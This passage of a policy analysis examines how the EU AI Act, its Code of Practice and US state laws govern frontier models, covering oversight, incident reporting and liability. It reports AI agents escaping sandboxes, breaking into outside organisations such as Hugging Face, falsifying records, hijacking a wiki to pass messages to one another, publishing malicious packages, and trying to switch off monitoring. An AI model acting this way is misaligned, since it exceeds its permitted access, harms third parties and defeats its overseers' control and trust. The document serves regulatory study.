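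No EU institution was among the early users. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, but the European Central Bank and several member states asked for access without success. Anthropic's launch announcement did not list the 40 other organisations, so some may have been companies in the EU.

In June, access widened to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). 9to5Mac (2026) reported that the partners were now in more than 15 countries and reportedly included Samsung and NATO, which is based in Brussels. Anthropic also agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which The Next Web described as the first EU institution to join. Negotiations over the terms took months. By September, ENISA was testing the successor model, Mythos 5, but not the newer version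 5.1, according to Techzine.

A restricted release can still place a model on the market. Article 3(10) sets no minimum number of customers and covers free supply, so access for one software company in Germany could be enough. April and May are harder to judge because every partner Anthropic had named was American. If Apple or Microsoft let engineers in their EU offices use the model, the Commission could argue that Anthropic had supplied it for use on the Union market. Anthropic could reply that it had supplied only the American parent company.

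In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS also asks whether the Act would apply if Anthropic blocked access from the EU but someone elsewhere used the model to hack systems in Europe. The words "output used in the Union" might cover this, but they apply only to AI systems and, according to recital 22, only to output intended for use in the EU.

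CMS also thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the exemption for testing before release. That is doubtful, because the partners were using the model to secure their own software and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Anthropic no doubt learned a lot about its model from this, but companies learn from every product they sell. The exemption would be almost unlimited if it covered any useful work that also gave the developer information.

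The duty to assess a model before its release may have applied anyway. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argues that the Act gave the AI Office a basis for some oversight if Anthropic planned to offer Mythos in the EU. In late May, Anthropic said it expected to bring "Mythos-class models" to all its customers within weeks. It had also signed the Code and briefed the Commission on Mythos's cyber risks. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, which Tech Jack Solutions describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. If that is correct, selling Fable 5 in the EU placed the underlying model on the market, and Anthropic could not treat Mythos 5 as an internal model.

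### California names internal use

California's SB 53 avoids much of this argument because it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, even if they have not sold it. Large developers must also explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their models.

| | AI Act, models with systemic risk | SB 53, large developers |
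|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Placing the model on the EU market | Training a frontier model |
| Internal use | Not named in Article 55; recital 97 exempts some of it | Named in the law |
| Regular reports on risks from internal use | None specifically required | A summary every three months |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

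OpenAI's research model would fall under the California provision if its training had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even though OpenAI never meant to release it. The American model that automates research would too, whether or not anyone in Europe used its output. The law would cover both Anthropic's own use of Mythos Preview and the access it gave its partners.

Some duties under SB 53 depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" inside the business, but Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define the word. A company might argue that a few weeks of security tests do not qualify, although OpenAI's agents did their damage within days. The state receives the developer's summary of the risks without the underlying test results, and no independent body has to verify the summary.

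California's fines are small for large AI developers. If the AI Act applied, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It would have to commit several hundred separate violations of California's law to risk a comparable sum.

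## Who decides whether a model is safe enough, and can the AI Office check?

When the AI Act covers a model, the company that developed it decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Act sets no maximum level of risk, and no authority has to approve the model first. The AI Office can examine the company's decision and the Commission can overturn it, but both depend heavily on information from the company and on the office having enough staff to check.

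### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model it plans to sell in the EU from 1 June 2027. On 1 February, it notifies the Commission that the model will pass the compute threshold. Under the Code's safety chapter, which the European Commission published, the company must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, so its deadline is 1 March. The framework sets out how the company assesses risks and decides whether to accept them. The company must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

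The framework lists the points during training at which the company will run quick tests, for example whenever training compute reaches a certain level. It defines the risk tiers and describes the safeguards each tier calls for. It also estimates when one of the company's models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning. The company must also disclose whether anyone outside it, such as a government, has a say in the decision to proceed, but it can comply by answering that nobody does.

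Before release, the company carries out a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for each, such as a criminal group using the model to shut down a hospital network. It then tests the model, studies past incidents and published research, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

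Once the company is satisfied, it sends the AI Office a report. This must include the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and samples of the model's test outputs. The office normally receives the report by the day of release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. In this example, the full report could arrive on 22 June, three weeks after customers started using the model.

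After release, the company must still monitor how people use the model and update the report, at least every six months if the model is among its most capable. It must also review its framework at least once a year and record any time it broke its own rules. Serious incidents have separate reporting rules.

### The company's own yardstick

Commitment 4 of the Code (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires signatories to specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and to use them to decide whether to proceed. The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

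Suppose two companies have equally capable models that each succeed in 30 percent of simulated attacks on a corporate network. One company's framework sets the next danger tier at 25 percent, so that company must add the safeguards it has tied to that tier. The other's sets it at 50 percent, so that company can release its model with the safeguards it already has. Both tiers are measurable, and both companies could write a plausible justification for their choice, because nobody knows how many real attacks a given success rate in a simulation would lead to.

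Such tiers still had no common standard when the Code came out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to start work on one. They favoured tying tiers to numerical estimates of expected harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, with systematic qualitative analysis where numbers are not available, and concluded that a complete standard would take further work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each wrote for themselves.

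The Code does limit this freedom. A company cannot choose a tier to suit its test results, because the AI Office already has its framework by then. It can update the framework later, but each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation. If the second company had moved its tier from 25 to 50 percent a week before release, the office would know. Companies must also define at least one tier that the model has not reached and leave a safety margin below it.

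The requirement that frameworks be "state-of-the-art" could become stricter over time. If most developers adopted the 25 percent tier, the second company would find it harder to defend its 50 percent. The Commission can also reject a company's judgement, even if the company has followed the Code.

The AI Frontiers commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the Code for turning the Act's broad requirements into concrete standards. The Code is concrete about procedure, specifying what a signatory must write down, when, and who will read it. But it is hardly more concrete than the Act about how much risk a company may impose on other people.

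### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions to the Code's rule that independent outsiders must test the model. A company can skip the outside test if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The first exception is fairly safe in the most important cases because similarity depends partly on benchmark results. For example, a model that is clearly better at hacking than its predecessors does not qualify for the exception for cyber offence. The exception mainly spares companies from paying for a new outside test of every minor update.

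The second exception could cover many more cases, because there are few qualified evaluators. To rely on it, the company must have searched for an evaluator in good time, for instance through a public call. The company also decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must treat the missing test as an additional source of uncertainty when it does so.

An outside evaluator is also less independent than an inspector, because the company usually chooses the evaluator and controls what it can see. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only one week of events. In July 2026, to address this problem, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose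 AI models*. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The scoring system would make it easier to reject evaluators that favour the developer, but it would not increase the number of good evaluators.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission's original list of signatories, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. This is a considerable gap, since the Commission's Henna Virkkunen says that the most capable models come from the United States and China.

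Companies that have not signed the Code still have to show that they comply. The Commission's guidelines suggest that they do this by comparing their own measures with the Code's and explaining any gaps. Meta, which rejected the Code, is therefore expected to make this comparison too, although it may argue that a different method works as well.

The main difference between signatories and other companies is how the AI Office learns about their models. Signatories send it their frameworks and reports on a fixed schedule, while other companies mostly provide information when the office asks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that companies outside the Code can expect more requests and must give more detailed answers. Signatories also benefit from Article 101, which requires the Commission to take commitments in a code of practice into account when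 it sets a fine.

### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which the AI Office uses on its behalf:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must explain why it needs them and set a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an interface or to the source code | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
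| 93 | Require the provider to fix a breach or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Act calls the measures in Article 93 "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. An AI Office that lacked the skills to evaluate a frontier model would therefore struggle to order safeguards for it. Article 93 does not explicitly require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or withdraws a model, but a court would expect evidence that such a drastic step was necessary.

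The 3 percent limit determines the maximum fine once a company's turnover exceeds €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower limit, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 also applies the 3 percent limit to those refusals. A Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), mentions fines of up to 7 percent, but that limit applies to the Act's banned practices.

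The Commission can also settle a case by making a company's offer to reduce a systemic risk legally binding, much as it does in competition law. Christoph thinks this could produce results without years of litigation, as long as the commitments are specific.

A company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, whereas it cannot sell a new medicine in the EU until a public authority has authorised it. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, so the AI Office could act early if something in a company's framework worried it. However, an evaluation does not by itself delay the release. To stop the release, the Commission would have to gather its evidence and restrict the model under Article 93 before the company's chosen date.

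### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In EU competition law, a simple request is the milder of two kinds. A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer, but it can be fined for not answering only if the Commission follows up with a binding decision. The AI Act procedure seems similar. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

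Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission sent the safety questions to only some developers of the most advanced models, because it had already been in close dialogue with others. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

Reports differ on who received which questions. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and put the safety questions to a smaller group. Reuters reported that more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security, and later about copyright and transparency. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the EU authorities, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. This fits Euractiv's version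 better. Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents became public in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported them on 9 October, the day Virkkunen held a special meeting with the Scientific Panel. The request to OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face incident. Constantin reports that the request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

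In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* shows that the Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to a report summarised by Uuk, the Commission also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

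By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, any measure under Article 93 or any fine. Four months is short by the standards of EU enforcement. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, whose rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December, but did not fine the company until December 2025. If the Commission opened a case against an AI developer now and moved at the same pace, it would issue a fine at the end of 2028, when the model would probably be long out of use.

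A fine for the Hugging Face incident itself would face another obstacle, because the agents broke in about three weeks before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August. OpenAI already had duties under Article 55 for its public models, but it could argue that the Commission cannot punish earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the weaknesses continued after 2 August, or if a company gave it misleading answers in the autumn.

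### About 40 people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk's summary of a New York Times article of 27 September puts the AI Office's safety unit at about 40. These may be two counts of the same unit. By one estimate, more than 30 models have passed the compute threshold, which would mean the unit has roughly one person per model.

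A single thorough investigation can take much of a small team's time. METR, for example, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimating how much the company's research had sped up. The AI Office has to consider several risks at every company whose models fall under Article 55, and it now also supervises many AI systems built on those models.

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the September figure. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the Scientific Panel in June 2026, which adds knowledge but not full-time staff. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

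Other sources of information may help a small office more than extra paperwork from companies. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has set up one tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee can tell the office that a company ignored a test result, which no official would find in the company's own report. But many people with such knowledge work in California, and EU whistleblower protection may not help them keep their jobs.

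### Self-declarations and the case for talking first

The AI Office regards its technical compliance dialogues with companies as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office had been holding these talks since 2025 and planned to intensify them after August.

There are good reasons for this approach. Nobody has settled how to test for loss of control, so a regulator that went straight to penalties would often punish companies for missing a standard that does not exist. Companies may also be more open about a worrying result if they do not expect it to become evidence against them. An engineer at the AI Office can suggest a better test in an afternoon, while a formal decision takes months and then goes to court.

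The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which organised the November open letter to the European Council, want the Commission to go further. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them. As Uuk summarises it, the letter calls on the Commission to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, among others. They also argue that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

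The letter is right that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. The company chooses the tests, runs most of them, sets the tiers and writes the report. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and samples of test results, and it can demand access to the model. But by December it had not announced that it had used that access, and until it does use it, it cannot know whether someone else running the tests would get the same results.

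Dialogue has had mixed results. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents that the AI Office found inadequate, so it sent formal requests, which is how the approach is supposed to work. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after the company had signed the Code and the office had been talking to developers for about a year. Better documents would probably not have helped, because OpenAI's own staff misunderstood for weeks what the agents were doing. Someone would have had to look at the agents' records while the tests were running. The dialogues are also confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what they achieve. After the summer's incidents, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

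Khutsishvili (2025) argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that the Act's definition of risk, as probability combined with severity, does not work for general-purpose models. It works in insurance, where there are records of thousands of similar fires or car crashes, but the effects of general-purpose models depend on how people and institutions use them and are hard to foresee. Regulators who receive risk assessments may therefore, she says, believe they understand a danger that nobody can measure. Better staffing would not solve this more basic problem. She adds that the Act's fixed categories could lock Europe into outdated ideas about AI.

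Some of this criticism is too harsh. Khutsishvili writes that the Act does not engage with concepts such as alignment and control, but recital 110 mentions both, and loss of control is on the Code's mandatory list. She also objects that the Act treats risk as a technical property of the model. But the Code requires signatories to consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when people use the model, though it covers the institutions that rely on the model in much less detail.

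Her central point about measurement is harder to dismiss. In the example of the two companies, each could send the AI Office a careful document full of numbers, and the Office still could not tell which company was right. The Code's safety margin is meant to allow for this uncertainty, but a company that cannot estimate a risk cannot know how large the margin should be.

Khutsishvili would rely on multidisciplinary monitoring bodies and treat categories as provisional, so that regulators could revise them as the science changes. The Scientific Panel and the yearly framework reviews already do some of this. But the approach fits poorly with the enforcement demanded in the open letter. To fine a company or take its model off the market, the Commission has to show that the company broke a rule that was clear at the time. Courts will be reluctant to uphold a penalty based on a category that the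 regulator calls provisional.

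## When must a company report that something went wrong?

The AI Office learns most of what it knows about advanced models from the companies that develop them, and it relies on Article 55(1)(c) in particular to learn of problems quickly. Under this provision, the provider of a model with systemic risk must record what it learns about serious incidents and how they might be corrected. It must pass this on "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The law firm network act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

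Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition fits general-purpose models badly. Herbosch and his co-author, Hannes Bastians, explain that legislators wrote it for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. This mismatch is the smaller problem, because a model can do little damage until someone connects it to tools, which makes it part of a system. Recital 115 also refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", so legislators clearly meant the duty to cover models.

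The bigger problem is that an event must be reported only if it "leads to" harm. The rest of Article 55 is meant to prevent large-scale damage, but on a literal reading a company does not have to report anything until some damage has occurred.

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025, covers only Article 73 and expressly excludes Article 55. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities (DLA Piper, 2025).

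### The Code's deadlines

For companies that have signed the Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of a model's weights | 5 days |
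| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

If the incident continues, the signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Companies that have not signed the Code have no fixed deadline, because Article 55 does not set one. The TechTimes story *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026) gives 15 days as the limit for all providers of models with systemic risk, but that figure comes from Article 73.

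The Code's deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July, two weeks after the main intrusion began. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by 20 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

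### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

Read literally, the definition in Article 3(49) does not cover the break-in. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. Bastians and Herbosch nevertheless conclude that OpenAI had to report it. They rely on the Commission's guidelines, which extend the definition to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". One of the guidelines' examples is "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. In that case the model is the attacker, so they argue that other attacks by a model count too. They also point out that the duty is meant to tell the regulator when a systemic risk is becoming real.

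This argument depends heavily on the word "self". A model that copies itself out breaches its own developer's security, whereas Hugging Face was an unrelated company. The guidelines fit the other half of the incident better, because the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI might therefore have had something to report even if the agents had never touched Hugging Face.

Bastians and Herbosch may also rule out an infringement of fundamental rights too quickly. They see no sign of one serious enough to count, but Article 3(49) does not require this kind of infringement to be serious. The agents obtained some private data. If that included personal data, and the incident breached data protection law, the definition might apply even without the guidelines.

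Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion also depends on facts that could easily have been different. The most important is that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July, two days before the main intrusion. They argue that its involvement was enough to trigger the duty to report, since involvement can be indirect, and that the report then had to cover the unreleased research model as well. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply. Küsters reads the law that way in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release.

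The breach also had to be "serious". Bastians and Herbosch point to the number of agents, their escape from isolation controls, and the records some of them falsified. A breach in which one agent read a single file on an outside server might not qualify. OpenAI had also signed the Code. A company that had not signed could argue that only the guidelines extend the definition to cyberattacks, and that the guidelines are not binding. The Commission would find it hard to fine such a company for not reporting a breach.

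OpenAI has not reported every similar event. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

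### When OpenAI told the AI Office

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post (Gao Ya, 2026). But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*).

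OpenAI made its public disclosure on 21 July, a day after it found the link. If the official is right, OpenAI must have told the Commission on one of those two days, well within the Code's deadline. Benifei's complaint may still be fair from his point of view, because a private notice to the AI Office does not reach members of Parliament.

It is less clear when OpenAI reported another incident. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission had received an incident report by 7 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*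 (2026), but a spokesperson would not say when it arrived. Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly, so whether OpenAI reported without undue delay depends on when the report arrived.

### Four variations

Suppose an agent tries to break into a hospital's network and the hospital's defences stop it. Article 3(49) does not cover this near miss because it causes no harm. The Code mentions near misses mainly as background that a signatory should include when it reports a serious incident, so the AI Office might hear of the failed attempt only after a successful one. Bastians and Herbosch think companies should report a near miss if it indicates a material increase in systemic risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) goes further and defines incidents as events that "did or could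 have caused harm". The German wiki case falls between a near miss and a harmful incident, since the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable damage, but OpenAI still reported it.

In the next variation, an agent leaves its sandbox and gains administrator rights on its developer's network. Staff shut it down within an hour, and nobody outside the company notices. If the Act covers the model, the company probably has to report this under the Commission's reading, as a serious breach of the infrastructure the model runs on. But if the agent only reaches the internet and does nothing there, the company could reasonably call the breach minor. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, so a report of the minor breach would have been the more useful warning.

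Harm outside the EU can also be reportable. In June, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. Except for breaches of EU fundamental-rights rules, Article 3(49) does not depend on where the harm occurs, so a death in Sydney is as reportable as one in Lisbon. Even if EU law is concerned only with risks to the EU, an incident in Australia is relevant when the company sells the same model in Europe, because the same failure could happen there.

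The clearest gap is dangerous behaviour during training. If a model repeatedly tries to switch off its monitoring and the developer trains this out of it, no harm has occurred, so there is no serious incident to report. Some of this may appear in the report that a signatory sends the AI Office when it releases the model. If the company never releases the model, the AI Office may never find out. Leaving such behaviour out of incident reports can be defended, since developers are supposed to find and fix it during training and testing. But a regulator would benefit from knowing if several companies began to see the same behaviour.

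### What regulators lose

When a company doesn't report an incident, other companies miss a warning. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its models had reached the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a registry for the Python programming language, and the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. This happened because Anthropic and a testing contractor had misunderstood each other and the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had said nothing. A regulator that heard about one such case could ask every other developer to check for the same mistake.

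Regulators also lose the details they need to judge how worrying an incident is. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists some of the questions that OpenAI's first announcement left open, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had and how much effort it took to stop them. Without the answers, it is difficult to tell whether the incident happened because the model was very capable or because the test was badly guarded. Voluntary disclosure is also unfair to the companies that volunteer information, because they attract more scrutiny than companies that say nothing.

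Even a complete report has limited value if nobody follows it up. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU rules because they do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

### The case against reporting everything

A duty to report every instance of misbehaviour would overwhelm the AI Office and make the few important reports easy to miss. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If one in a hundred of the runs Anthropic reviewed had contained such an attempt, and each attempt required a report, that review alone would have produced about 1,400 reports for a safety unit of about 40 people.

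Broad duties to report whatever tests reveal can also discourage companies from testing thoroughly, unless the law sets a minimum standard for testing. Arnold and Llerena add that urgent paperwork can distract staff from stopping the incident. They suggest a short notice first and a full report later, with periodic summaries for less urgent events.

Drawing the line between the two extremes is harder. Bastians and Herbosch propose that companies report a near miss when it materially increases systemic risk. California's law uses a similar phrase, and Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot tell whether risk has increased until someone has investigated. The proposed test has the same problem. A better trigger would be an event that staff can observe, such as a model leaving its sandbox or using a password that nobody gave it, with exceptions for trivial cases.

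### California's law, and New York's from 2027

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same definition but is not yet in force.

| | AI Act, with the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From the start of 2027 |
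| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Cyberattack by a model that injures nobody | Reportable if serious, on the Commission's reading | Usually not reportable | Usually not reportable |

The American definition has four categories. The first two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is catastrophic harm, with SB 53's usual thresholds of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. No harm is required, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

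Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face incident met this last definition, partly because there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified records that investigators described in August make the case for deception much stronger. But the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is still hard to meet. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

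SB 53 also requires much less information than the Code. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, a developer only has to give the incident's date, describe it briefly, explain why the law applies and state whether the model was in internal use. But unlike the AI Act, SB 53 does not let a developer avoid reporting merely by keeping the model in-house. California may also close some of the gaps, since an executive order directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

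### What insiders can add

People who work with AI providers can report suspected breaches to the AI Office even if the company has not, using the office's secure and confidential whistleblower tool, Gao reports. They can stay anonymous and still answer the office's follow-up questions. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive, (EU) 2019/1937, has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from dismissal and other retaliation.

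Letting staff report directly to the AI Office could be especially useful when they disagree about how serious an event is. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue after the alarm of 27 June, a colleague who thought this reckless could have told the AI Office that day, without having to show that the event met the Code's definition of a reportable incident.

However, the tool and the directive are for breaches of the law, and a near miss that a company had no duty to report may not be a breach. The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information fell within its scope, but an engineer would need legal advice to be confident of that. Staff in California have even less protection, because SB 53 covers certain safety employees who go to the state's attorney general or federal authorities but does not list foreign regulators.

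Insiders also cannot report a problem that nobody at the company has noticed. Outside researchers found the German wiki, where the agents' messages had been publicly visible for months.

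## Who pays for large-scale damage?

Victims receive no money from incident reports or fines. Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports Brando Benifei's complaint that a fine can punish a breach without compensating anyone.

Victims have to sue for compensation, and the main EU law for doing so changes on 9 December 2026. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI systems.

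### Who can claim, and for what

The directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Any natural person can claim, including a bystander who has never used the product. Companies cannot, except that an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the victim's claim. The directive covers:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
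- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for work.

People who suffer such damage can also claim for the financial losses that follow from it, such as lost wages after an injury. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Financial loss without such damage does not count, and neither do privacy violations or discrimination. The 1985 rules excluded property damage below €500 and let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products at €70 million. The new directive removes the €500 minimum and forbids caps.

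The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) made this cutoff a day earlier than in the original text. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those cover software. Models already on sale by the cutoff therefore start outside the new directive. But an update that substantially changes a product's risks can make it count as a new product, so a provider that keeps upgrading an old model may bring it under the directive.

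Unlike the AI Act, the Product Liability Directive needs national laws to put it into effect. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing them, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. If a country is late, victims normally can't rely on the directive against a private company. They have to use the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the state for missing the deadline.

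### What a victim must prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Few people could prove this about an AI model without help. Once a claim is plausible, a court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form that people can understand. The court must presume a defect if:

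- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

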